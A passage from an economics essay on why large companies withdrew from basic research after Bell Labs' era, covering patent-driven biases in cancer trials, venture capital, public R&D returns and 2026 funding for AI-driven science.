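Monopoly income is the most common explanation. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* points out that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research, dominated their markets too. A steady income made it easier to wait years for a result, but many countries had telephone monopolies with captive customers, and few had a laboratory like Bell's. Hannay told Physics Today in 1976 that most foreign telephone systems did not make their own equipment, and he attributed the Bell System's superiority to having research, production and service under one owner. He was defending AT&T against the second lawsuit at the time, but the history of the transistor partly supports him, since developing it took physicists, metallurgists and development engineers, who all worked for the same organization.

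Nelson emphasized the breadth of the company's technology, which gave it more chances to use an unexpected result. The Bell System had problems to solve in fields from acoustics to the chemistry of materials. But 58 percent of the patents it had to license in 1956 were mainly useful outside telecommunications, where the decree barred it from doing business. AT&T kept expanding the Labs anyway, so breadth probably better explains why the Labs had so many good questions to work on than why AT&T kept funding the research.

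Former employees tend to credit the people who worked there. In *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, Noll (2015) gives first place to talented staff and to managers who had risen from technical jobs, and calls stable funding another critical factor. The effects of talent and funding are hard to separate. Mervin Kelly, who later ran the Labs, could hire the best young physicists in the 1930s because he had money when most universities did not. Managers could leave those physicists alone for years because nobody was waiting for a profit.

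The war also helped. The germanium in Bardeen and Brattain's experiment was good enough largely because of radar research, and the armed forces were early users of transistors. Antitrust pressure mostly explains who benefited, since it made AT&T share inventions it already had.

The two natural experiments cannot show which explanation matters most, because both measure what happened when other companies gained access to AT&T's patents or customers. Nobody has run an experiment in which half of a laboratory gets freedom and a steady budget and the other half gets quarterly targets.

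That leaves mostly case histories, and the transistor is famous because it succeeded. Nelson warned against generalizing from it. A fair test of research freedom would also count the scientists who had just as much freedom and found nothing useful, but few people write their histories. The transistor also may not have depended on Bell Labs. Many physicists already thought a semiconductor amplifier was possible, and Nelson believed that the work at Purdue might have led to one. If Purdue had produced one five years after Bell Labs did, the Labs' contribution would be five extra years of transistors, still a very large return on half a million dollars.

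## Why did large companies withdraw from basic science?

In 1996 AT&T split off most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent. Lucent's scientists published about 1,400 papers a year in the 1990s and about 750 a year in the 2000s. Losing the income from a telephone monopoly helps explain that decline, but companies that had never run a telephone network also cut back on science.

### The size of the withdrawal

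Research, basic and applied together, fell from about 30 percent of American business R&D in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015, according to Arora and colleagues. The rest was development. In 2023 companies spent 6 percent of their R&D budgets on basic research and 15 percent on applied research, a total of 21 percent, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. (NCSES is the federal agency for science statistics.)

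The small rise in the 2023 figure may not be a recovery, because some companies changed their reporting that year and left out spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. In *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), NCSES warns that the new figures are not fully comparable with earlier ones. If most of the spending left out was for development, research's share would have risen even if companies spent no more on research.

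"Withdrawal" also describes research's share of company R&D budgets better than the amount companies spend on it. Business funding of R&D grew from 1.81 percent of GDP in 2014 to 2.54 percent in 2024, so if research stayed at a fifth of that funding, research spending grew by about 40 percent relative to the economy. Companies paid for 34 percent of the country's basic research in 2024, and that share has been growing, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). Because federal R&D funding has fallen a great deal relative to GDP since the 1960s, the 6 percent of business R&D funding that goes to basic research now makes up a large part of the national total.

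The decline is clearer inside individual companies. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, matched 452,297 scientific papers to the listed American companies whose employees wrote them. Papers per company fell by about 20 percent a decade between 1980 and 2006. Newly listed companies that published little caused part of the fall, but companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. Output in the most influential quarter of journals fell by more than 30 percent a decade, while output in the least influential quarter hardly changed.

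In the 1960s DuPont's central laboratory published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. The company's papers fell from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, and in January 2016 it closed the laboratory as a research unit. Arora and colleagues' history includes two counts of DuPont's patents. One rises from about 1,600 in 1994 to nearly 3,500 in 2012, but the other falls from 506 a year in the 1990s to 475 in the 2000s, so the rise in patents is much less certain than the fall in papers.

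The number of people with doctorates at General Electric's corporate laboratory fell from 1,649 in 1979 to 475 in 1998, while the company's sales quadrupled. GE's output of papers later recovered from about 470 a year in the 1990s to nearly 1,000 a year in the early 2010s, but it still declined relative to the company's R&D budget.

### Xerox PARC and IBM

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) invented the graphical user interface, which lets people operate a computer by pointing at pictures instead of typing commands. Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. Xerox mainly sold copiers, so it was poorly placed to profit from a discovery about computers, which fits Nelson's argument about breadth. In 2002 Xerox turned PARC into a separate company.

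PARC became a warning to managers at other companies, who feared paying for a laboratory with no connection to the rest of the business. Its interface spread to nearly every personal computer, but Xerox's shareholders gained little, which makes PARC an unusually clear example of research with a high social return and a low private one.

IBM kept its laboratories but shifted them toward commercial work. From 1989, its scientists had to earn between a quarter and half of the points in their performance reviews through patents. In the mid-1990s, chief executive Louis Gerstner steered research toward commercial applications. IBM received 853 patents in 1992 and 3,626 in 2006. It also published fewer papers, but estimates of the decline differ widely. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* reports a fall from 1,212 papers in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while a later count by some of the same economists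 shows a fall from an average of 1,929 a year in the 1990s to 1,754 in the 2000s.

### Useless, expensive or unprofitable?

The evidence goes against the idea that companies cut research because science had become less useful for inventing things. Arora and colleagues found that patents cited science as much as before, and that the science they cited was no older. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) also finds that building on science gives companies a competitive advantage.

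Between 1980 and 2006, a company's record of scientific papers added less and less to its stock market value and to the price a buyer would pay for the whole company, while the value of patents held up. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that research had become more expensive, because higher costs should have made existing scientific expertise more expensive to copy and therefore more valuable to investors. The decline suggests that companies expected less profit from doing science themselves, though investors who had simply become impatient would also have valued that science less.

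Companies may also have kept doing research but stopped publishing it. IBM's points system would have had that effect. But a scientist short of time would probably drop the minor papers first, and the decline was mainly in the important ones. Official spending figures, which don't depend on publication, also show a shift from research to development.

Drug companies are the main exception. Eli Lilly's papers rose from 508 a year in the 1990s to 884 in the 2000s, although its R&D budget grew even faster. Pfizer's rose from 1,616 a year in the 2000s to 2,022 in the early 2010s. Academic biology is unusually close to the products these companies sell. In the mid-1990s, 58 percent of drug companies' laboratory managers said they had got ideas for new projects from academic or government research, compared with 32 percent across manufacturing. Patents protect drugs better than they protect most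 other inventions, and published results help companies persuade regulators and doctors. Federal funding for biomedical research also grew from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015, which gave company scientists more to build on.

### Rivals and narrower companies

Part of the lost profit went to competitors, whose growing use of published corporate science probably explains about a fifth of the fall in papers. Tougher competition may have contributed in other ways, but economists disagree about whether it discourages or encourages innovation. Competition lowers the profits that pay for research, but it can also lead a company to invent something new to escape its rivals. Arora and colleagues cite one study in which European companies facing more Chinese imports patented more and spent more on R&D, and another in which American manufacturers facing more Chinese imports patented less.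 Neither study measures scientific research, whose results are harder to protect from competitors than a patented product.

From the 1980s, investors also pressed American companies to sell businesses unrelated to their main one. According to Nelson's argument, selling these businesses left the companies with fewer uses for an unexpected discovery. Moving factories abroad may have had a similar effect by separating researchers from production engineers. These explanations are plausible and fit what happened at PARC, but Arora and colleagues discuss them without testing them.

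Successful companies also cut back on basic science, so financial trouble is a poor general explanation. Companies whose sales at least doubled between 1980 and 1990 published about 21 fewer papers a year by the end of that decade.

### Buying inventions instead of making them

When DuPont began its polymer research in the 1920s, few universities could have done the work for it. By the 1980s, universities did far more research, and the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let them own and license inventions from federally funded projects. Universities received 380 patents in 1980 and 3,088 in 2009. Start-ups, often founded by professors, turned some of those inventions into products or sold them to large companies. In a survey of more than 6,000 American companies, 49 percent of those that had introduced an innovation between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product had come from outside the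 company.

This is probably the best-supported explanation. It also fits the finding that companies did less of their own research when universities produced finished inventions, but not when universities produced only new knowledge. But the causation may run partly the other way, because scientists who lose their projects in a corporate laboratory can leave and found start-ups.

University science is an imperfect substitute for a company's own, since competitors can read it too. *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* (Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, 2021) found that companies gain little on average from using public science, especially in crowded fields. They gain more when they use it first, partly because they can obtain broader patents.

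Congress and the courts strengthened patents in the 1980s, which could have either discouraged or encouraged research within companies. An inventor with a strong patent can show an idea to a buyer without losing it, so buying inventions became easier. But strong patents also encourage a company's own follow-up research, as Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) found in *(When) Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?*. Stronger patents can therefore explain the withdrawal only if they encouraged companies to buy inventions more than they encouraged in-house research.

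The effect of antitrust policy is just as ambiguous. Ashish Arora calls antitrust "a double-edged sword" in *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. In the middle of the century, the government made it hard for leading companies to grow by buying others, so many built laboratories to create new businesses. When enforcement relaxed in the 1980s, they could buy start-ups instead. But the government also brought cases against nearly every company with a major laboratory, including DuPont, IBM and Xerox. Successful cases could reduce the profits that paid for research, as the breakup of the Bell System did.

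### The loss of a guaranteed customer

During the Cold War, a company that won a technical competition for the US government could often expect to win the production contract as well. Suppose a company can spend $5 million of its own money on research for a new radar part. The research would give it an even chance of producing the best design, and making the part would earn it $20 million. If the best design always wins the production contract, the research is worth $10 million on average. If the government instead lets every company bid to make the part, and the designer wins only one time in three, the research is worth about $3.3 million on average. That is less than the research costs, so the company should not do it.

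Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca studied how often the government offered this kind of guarantee. Arora and colleagues report the study's figures in a 2023 summary. Production contracts awarded without competition fell from nearly 60 percent of all federal contracts in 1980 to about 30 percent in the mid-1990s, and stayed near that level until 2020. Contracts with companies that produced no science rose from about 5 percent of the total in 2000 to over 40 percent in 2020.

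The loss of guaranteed orders probably mattered a good deal to electronics and aerospace companies. It could also explain why drug companies were an exception, since they depended much less on military orders. But most of the change was over by the mid-1990s, while the number of papers companies published kept falling relative to their sales until 2015. American purchasing rules can hardly have caused the similar rate of decline in European companies' papers between 1997 and 2007.

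### Shareholders and buybacks

Many people blame Wall Street. Tsao (2025) argues in *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* that the great laboratories ended because companies made profit their main goal, but offers no data. Some companies did face pressure from investors. DuPont closed its central laboratory after a campaign by the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Ralph Gomory, a former head of research at IBM, told Arora and colleagues that the company had played down its invention of the scanning tunneling microscope, which won a Nobel Prize in 1986, because it feared its share price would drop.

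Investors also hold shares for much less time than they used to. On the New York Stock Exchange, 12 percent of shares changed hands in 1960 and 73 percent in 1987. By 2010, annual trading on American exchanges had reached 300 percent of all shares, which implies an average holding period of four months. An investor who plans to sell in four months has little reason to care about a laboratory that might produce something in fifteen years. But some of this turnover comes from high-speed traders, who don't tell managers what to do.

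The evidence that shareholder pressure for short-term profits caused the withdrawal is weak. In Europe, privately owned companies reduced their publications about as fast as listed ones. Drug companies' shareholders are as impatient as those of other companies, yet drug companies fund projects that take more than a decade. The number of papers DuPont published had been falling for two decades when it closed the laboratory. But some researchers find that activist hedge funds push managers away from long-term research, so pressure may have determined what happened to particular laboratories that were already in decline.

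A popular version of this explanation blames share buybacks, but they don't account for companies moving their R&D budgets from research to development. In a buyback, a company spends cash on its own shares, usually to raise their price. The timing roughly fits, because buybacks became much more common after 1982, when US regulators gave companies some legal protection for them. However, money spent on buybacks is unavailable for development as well as research, and companies' total R&D spending grew faster than the economy, though it might have grown faster still without buybacks.

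### Did the withdrawal slow innovation?

Arora thinks that most companies acted rationally when they cut research, but that the economy lost something. With Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh, he argues that universities and start-ups do some of a corporate laboratory's work badly. University scientists tend to divide a problem into parts that each make a good paper, and someone else has to combine them. Start-ups try to do this, but few can afford many kinds of specialist. Google's translation system needed computer scientists, software engineers, database engineers and chip designers working together, and it is hard to imagine a start-up employing them all.

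Start-ups also need large companies as customers and acquirers. A chemical company that no longer employs research chemists may lack the expertise to judge a start-up's new material. With fewer companies able to judge the material, the start-up has to develop it further with its own money and will probably be acquired for less.

*The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, measuring how often patents cite scientific papers. Citations to novel science have fallen, a decline correlated with large companies' withdrawal, especially from the physical sciences. Patents increasingly drew on science in fields that venture-backed start-ups had entered, but those start-ups were mostly in the life sciences and information technology. Both large companies and start-ups neglected chemicals and materials.

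The comparison between fields makes this more convincing than two national trends moving together would, but the evidence is still only a correlation. If new discoveries in chemistry had become harder to turn into products for some other reason, companies would have cited them less and also done less chemistry, which would produce the same pattern. Patent citations are also an imperfect measure. Arts and Melluso point out in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* that they mainly serve to define what a patent legally covers, so they can miss ideas that an inventor used.

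Arora and colleagues also suggest that the rise and fall of corporate laboratories matches that of American productivity growth, but the dates don't fit very well. In the figures they use, fast growth ended around 1970, but they date the laboratories' best years from the 1930s to the 1980s, so the withdrawal may have prolonged the slowdown but can't have started it.

The new division of labor has also worked very well in some cases. University of Pennsylvania researchers did some of the basic science behind the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, start-ups such as BioNTech and Moderna developed much of the technology, and Pfizer tested, made and distributed one of the vaccines. But biology is the field where this arrangement should work best, so the vaccines are weak evidence of how well it works for batteries or new alloys.

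AI research is the clearest sign that companies will still pay for science when they expect to profit from it. Companies' share of the papers at leading AI conferences tripled between 2004 and 2016. By 2018 Google employed more than 1,700 AI researchers. They could train image-recognition systems on a private collection of 300 million pictures, while one of the largest public collections from a university had about a million. Competitors could read Google's papers but couldn't repeat much of the work without similar data, so Google could publish a great deal and still expect to profit from the research.

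## How do commercial returns change which research gets done?

The research project that earns a company the most profit may not be the most useful one. Cancer research is a good field for studying this difference because survival rates give a rough idea of how long each treatment will take to test. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) starts with the example of lung cancer. In the previous five years, US regulators had approved eight new drugs for it, all for patients with the most advanced form. One of them, Avastin, extended patients' survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind.

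### Treatments that take too long to test

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies file before clinical trials begin, because a rival might otherwise file first, so each year of trials removes a year of protected sales. A cancer trial usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes the most time when patients already live for many years. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 are typical. A private company paid for the 3-year trial in patients with advanced cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not spread.

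Suppose a company is considering two drugs with trials of these lengths. Each costs $500 million to develop and is certain to work. Drug A, for advanced cancer, earns $100 million a year until its patent expires and is worth $300 million a year to society for as long as people use it. Drug B, for early cancer, is worth three times as much by both measures. Cheap copies end the profits when the patent expires, but people go on using both drugs indefinitely. Discounting future money at 5 percent a year gives these values:

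| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trials | 3 years | 18 years |
| Patent life left when sales begin | 17 years | 2 years |
| Value to society | $5.4 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Value to the company | $1.02 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Value to the company if the 20 years began at first sale | $1.13 billion | $1.63 billion |

The company develops Drug A and drops Drug B, although Drug B is worth more to society even after the long wait. Starting the patent at first sale would reverse the company's choice. But that wouldn't help much if the company were also more impatient than society. At a discount rate of 10 percent, Drug B would be worth only about $505 million to the company even with the later patent, barely more than it cost. (The example ignores a 1984 law that extends some drug patents.)

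To see whether real companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by a type and stage of cancer. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent. About 6,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, who had a survival rate of about 70 percent. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

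Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. Leukemias and other blood cancers help test this explanation, because regulators often accept blood-cell counts and similar measures, called surrogate endpoints, as evidence that a drug for them works. A surrogate endpoint allows a short trial even in patients who live for many years. Among blood cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. Blood cancers could be easier to study for other reasons, but blood cancers with low survival rates, where a surrogate saves little time, had about as many trials as other cancers with similar survival.

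A long wait also makes a treatment less valuable to society, so public funders should also prefer short trials to some extent. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer public trials, and private trials fell by about a further 4.4 percent. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor. The registry doesn't name a sponsor for about half of all trials, which makes the totals uncertain but probably doesn't explain the pattern. All six approved prevention drugs relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

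The study estimates that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because the need for long trials discouraged research. This figure overstates the harm from the profit motive, since public funders also do fewer long trials. The study also can't show how much of the shortfall in private research comes from patents and how much from impatience, so it gives little idea of what patent reform alone would achieve.

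### Who controls the results

Ownership of a discovery can also affect the research that builds on it. The race to sequence the human genome gave economists an unusually clean way to test this. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, posted its sequences online within 24 hours. The company Celera started sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Celera used contracts to protect its data on genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. It charged companies substantial fees and required them to negotiate a license for any commercial discovery. The protection for each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

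*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) identified 1,682 genes that Celera had held in this way, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects human traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

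The public project might have sequenced the most promising genes first and left Celera with the rest. Williams therefore examined whether research on a gene increased once Celera's protection ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer received less research. Together, the estimates suggest that the protection reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent. That is a large effect for a restriction that lasted at most two years and that everyone knew was temporary.

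Celera may still have done more good than harm. After it entered the race, the public project moved its planned completion from 2005 to 2003. Having the whole genome two years sooner could easily be worth more than the research lost on 6 percent of the genes.

A later study of gene patents, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), reached a different result. It found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment. It also found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, and also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

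Both findings can be right, because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. A patented sequence stays in the public databases where scientists look for genes, and its owner may never object when researchers use it, but Celera's terms applied to anyone who used its data. Celera's protection was also easy to avoid, since a company could study one of the many free genes during the two years it lasted, while few would wait 20 years for a patent to expire. The comparison groups also differ, because Celera's genes were compared with genes that were free from the start, and patented genes were compared with genes in unsuccessful applications, which may have discouraged other researchers while they were pending.

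The evidence on gene patents therefore gives little support, at least on average, to Nelson's fear that patents on basic science slow progress. A few patents could still have blocked a great deal of work, even with an average effect near zero. Control over data or materials seems more worrying. Williams cites a study of genetically engineered mice on which DuPont held rights. When the restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40 percent relative to papers on other mice.

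### When university researchers lose federal grants

In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Department's funding for computer science research at universities from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) tested whether private money has the same results as federal money. They linked every research grant at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 to patents, biomedical publications and tax records. They then compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding had temporarily dropped by at least 40 percent with researchers whose fields had no such cut.

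| Outcome for researchers in a field that was cut | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | up 29% |
| Publications | down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | down about 80% |

The lost publications tended to be basic research that other scientists would have cited often, while the additional patents tended to be less cited and useful in fewer fields. Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because it should have reduced patents as well. A simple move toward applied work doesn't explain the results either, since it should have led to more start-ups.

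Babina and colleagues mostly attribute the changes to contracts. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or start a company, while corporate sponsors tend to demand broad rights to whatever the researchers discover. Of the university researchers' patents that ended up with a private company, more than 40 percent belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

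Patents and start-ups are rare, so the large percentages involve fairly few people. The cuts were also narrow and temporary. A broad, lasting cut, like the one the United States made in the 1970s, could have different effects. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) reports that military funding of university research fell by nearly two thirds by the middle of that decade and never fully recovered. Young scientists who had depended on it were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some became more likely to patent, but companies did not replace the research these scientists had been doing, and science-based innovation in the affected technologies appears to have declined overall.

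### What venture capital leaves out

Start-ups took over part of the work that large companies gave up, but investors choose which start-ups to fund. The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda, whom Arora and colleagues cite, argue that venture capital focuses narrowly on software, digital products and biotechnology. It neglects semiconductors and other hardware, materials and clean energy.

A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and most of its companies fail. It therefore does best with ideas whose flaws can be found early. Suppose an idea has a 10 percent chance of being worth $500 million, and developing it fully costs $60 million. If a $2 million prototype shows whether the idea will work, the fund spends the other $58 million only one time in ten. On average it spends $7.8 million and gets back $50 million. If nobody can tell whether the idea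 will work until the fund has spent all $60 million, the fund loses an average of $10 million on the same idea.

Software suits this method because a start-up can quickly put a product in front of customers. Biotechnology is slow and expensive, but trials take place in phases, patents are strong, and a large drug company may buy a promising drug before the trials are finished. A drug start-up also knows that people will want a treatment that works. A company with a new battery material, however, may need to build a pilot plant before it learns whether it can make the material cheaply, and it must then find out whether anyone will redesign a battery around it.

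Even a successful materials start-up may keep little of the value it creates, because the decline of corporate research has left fewer companies that might acquire it. If only one company can use an invention, that company has no reason to offer a high price.

AI has also advanced fastest where results are quick and cheap to check, so private investment and AI progress may be concentrated in the same fields. A better simulation of how batteries age would help investors as well as chemists, because a fund could abandon a bad material before paying to build a plant.

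### What public money buys

Public funders can pay for research that has no owner and may not be useful for decades, but they can also choose badly. Economy-wide estimates, such as Jones and Summers's 67 percent return, combine public and private research. Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that these estimates can't show whether government research has a higher or lower return than average.

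Some of the best evidence on a single program comes from medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications under rigid rules, which sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to their promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. This figure excludes unpatented improvements in medical care.

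A related study by Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat looked at which NIH grants had helped produce patents and found no significant difference between basic and applied grants, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017). A funder who wants commercial results from medical research therefore has little reason to avoid basic science.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates returns for the economy as a whole, using a classification of every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five major federal agencies. Increases in nondefense research funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. The December 2025 version estimates a return of 140 to 210 percent, at least twice Jones and Summers's figure. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because large budget changes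 have been rare and their effects take years to appear, so other events can easily affect the estimate.

An earlier version of the study found that defense research had no significant effect on productivity. According to a summary by ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, the study's explanation was that the public often has to wait a long time for access to military innovations. This is compatible with the damage that followed the military cuts of the 1970s, because those cuts affected university research, which scientists mostly publish, whereas much defense spending goes to developing weapons.

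Public money could still be wasteful if it only replaced what companies would have spent anyway. Babina and colleagues found that private funding rose when federal grants fell, but not enough to make up the loss. The NIH result suggests that public research encourages companies to invent. However, Arora and colleagues found that companies do less research of their own when universities offer finished inventions. Public science seems to give companies more to develop and somewhat less reason to do science themselves. That is a reasonable division of labor as long as the public funding continues.

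### Which projects could AI make profitable?

In Budish and colleagues' model, a company develops an invention if its expected profit over the remaining patent life is at least as large as the cost. AI could lower the cost, raise the chance of success or shorten the wait. In the following example, which uses invented figures, AI changes only the cost, making research 80 percent cheaper but leaving the cost of clinical trials the same. Drug B's $500 million cost is $200 million for research and $300 million for trials. The last project is the basic research example from the discussion of spillovers, with its ten-year delay.

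| Project | Research cost | Trial cost | Expected profit before costs | Total cost with AI | Worth doing with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for a rare disease | $200 million | $100 million | $250 million | $140 million | yes |
| Drug B | $200 million | $300 million | $243 million | $340 million | no |
| Trial of exercise to prevent heart disease | $10 million | $90 million | none | $92 million | no |
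| Basic research project | $10 million | none | $2.9 million | $2 million | yes |

None of these projects was profitable before research became cheaper. The drug for a rare disease becomes profitable because most of its cost was research. The exercise trial stays unprofitable however cheap research becomes, because a company can't charge people for exercising. Budish and colleagues use this example to show that a discovery can be very valuable and still earn nothing.

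The $2.9 million is based on the company keeping a quarter of the basic research project's benefits. If AI also made it easier for rivals to use the results, and the company's share fell below about 17 percent, the project would lose money again. Cheaper research also lowers the cost of imitation, so companies may publish less.

Some drugs mainly need shorter trials to attract investment. Comparing blood cancers with other cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting the delay before sales by one year would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent. AI helps when it speeds up the work that comes after a company has found a molecule. Finding the molecule faster doesn't necessarily help, because the patent clock usually starts only once the company has it.

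A reliable surrogate endpoint would help far more. If it cut Drug B's trials from 18 years to 8, the drug would be worth about $1.9 billion to the company. AI might well find a promising candidate surrogate in existing patient records, but confirming it would take a long study of its own. Every company with a similar drug could then use the result, so no single company has much reason to pay for the study.

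## Who pays for AI-driven science now, and on what terms?

Most of the new private money goes to companies that hope to sell something specific, above all drugs. Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded inside Google's parent company Alphabet in 2021, designs drugs with AI. On November 17, 2026, it announced that it had raised $5 billion in a round led by the venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with Alphabet and the UK Sovereign AI Fund also taking part (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). This was its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*) and brought its total to $7.7 billion (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*). At the time, none of its drugs had entered clinical trials.

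Start-ups that combine AI with automated laboratories have raised less. Periodic Labs, which hired more than 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google, announced a $300 million funding round in September 2025. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia and Jeff Bezos joined it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). Lila Sciences, which is building what it calls AI Science Factories, closed a $350 million round the following month, bringing its total to $550 million, according to its *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025). In June 2026 Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion more at a valuation of roughly $8.5 billion before the new money, though Sacra's *Lila Sciences* describes the terms as not final. Episteme, a new laboratory in San Francisco,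 has backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, as Quartz reported.

Venture funds usually avoid projects that require expensive equipment before anyone can find their flaws, so their interest in laboratories is a change. That interest may not outlast the enthusiasm for AI. Quartz doubts that investors would be eager to pay for open-ended research without that enthusiasm.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own science teams, but none seems to publish a separate budget for them. OpenAI does give figures for its support of outside research. It has committed more than $250 million through 2027, including $50 million for research institutions, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. For the Genesis Mission, the company promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million in access to its coding tool, or $2,000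 each. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) adds $3 million in computing for two large projects, one of them a search for better superconductors, and an offer to sell up to $10 million in usage for $2.5 million.

Much of this support is access to OpenAI's products, valued at prices the company sets. Providing this access presumably costs OpenAI less than the stated amounts, and it brings in expert users whose feedback improves the products. The scientists benefit too, but they can't use the access to cover other expenses, such as a technician's salary.

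The Genesis Mission itself had grown to nearly 300 projects by its first anniversary in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* summarizes. The wider federal picture is less generous. The Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would have cut federal R&D spending by 22 percent and the National Science Foundation's funding by half. Congress did not enact that proposal. But the federal share of funding for basic research had already fallen, from 52 percent in 2012 to 41 percent in 2023, while the business share rose from 21 to 35 percent, by Quartz's figures. (A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer dollars, since business spending grew so quickly.)

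Governments still spend much more on science than the new private funders do. Isomorphic, Periodic and Lila have announced a combined total of about $8.5 billion in funding since they started, while the US government spent $29 billion on biomedical research in 2015 alone.

### What academic scientists can afford

Training a leading AI model costs far more than a university research group can pay. Distressed Scientists' *The Next Bell Labs*, an essay on who could run a modern Bell Labs, puts the cost of a training run at $7 million to $10 million for 10^25 computing operations and $70 million to $100 million for 10^26. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. At the essay's prices, a single run for one of those models would cost less than about $100 million, not counting staff and failed experiments.

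Using a finished model is much cheaper than training one. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI put the computing cost of ten new mathematical results at about $2,000. That figure leaves out the cost of training the model and the human work around it. A mathematics department could easily afford $200 per result, but OpenAI attributed the results to an internal model, so the department could not have bought the same attempt.

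Demand for free access is high. By August 10, 2026, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for 10,000 places and decided to choose by lottery. OpenAI said the applications represented up to 65,000 researchers, a figure that assumes every applicant would invite the maximum of four colleagues. In November the company raised its target from 100,000 researchers to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new grants. Each gives a scientist and up to two collaborators subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*.

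A scientist who relies on such a program has little protection if the company ends it or changes the terms. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are one alternative. *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI* (Strasser, 2026) points out that a laboratory can run them on its own machines, which may cost less and keeps its data private. Another alternative is public computing, which mathematicians called for in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The terms of access matter to more scientists every year. *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) reports that the use of AI models has grown almost exponentially across nearly all sciences for over a decade.

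### AI companies and Bell Labs

| Condition | Bell Labs before 1984 | Leading AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Telephone bills | Investors, lenders and customers; in Google's case also advertising |
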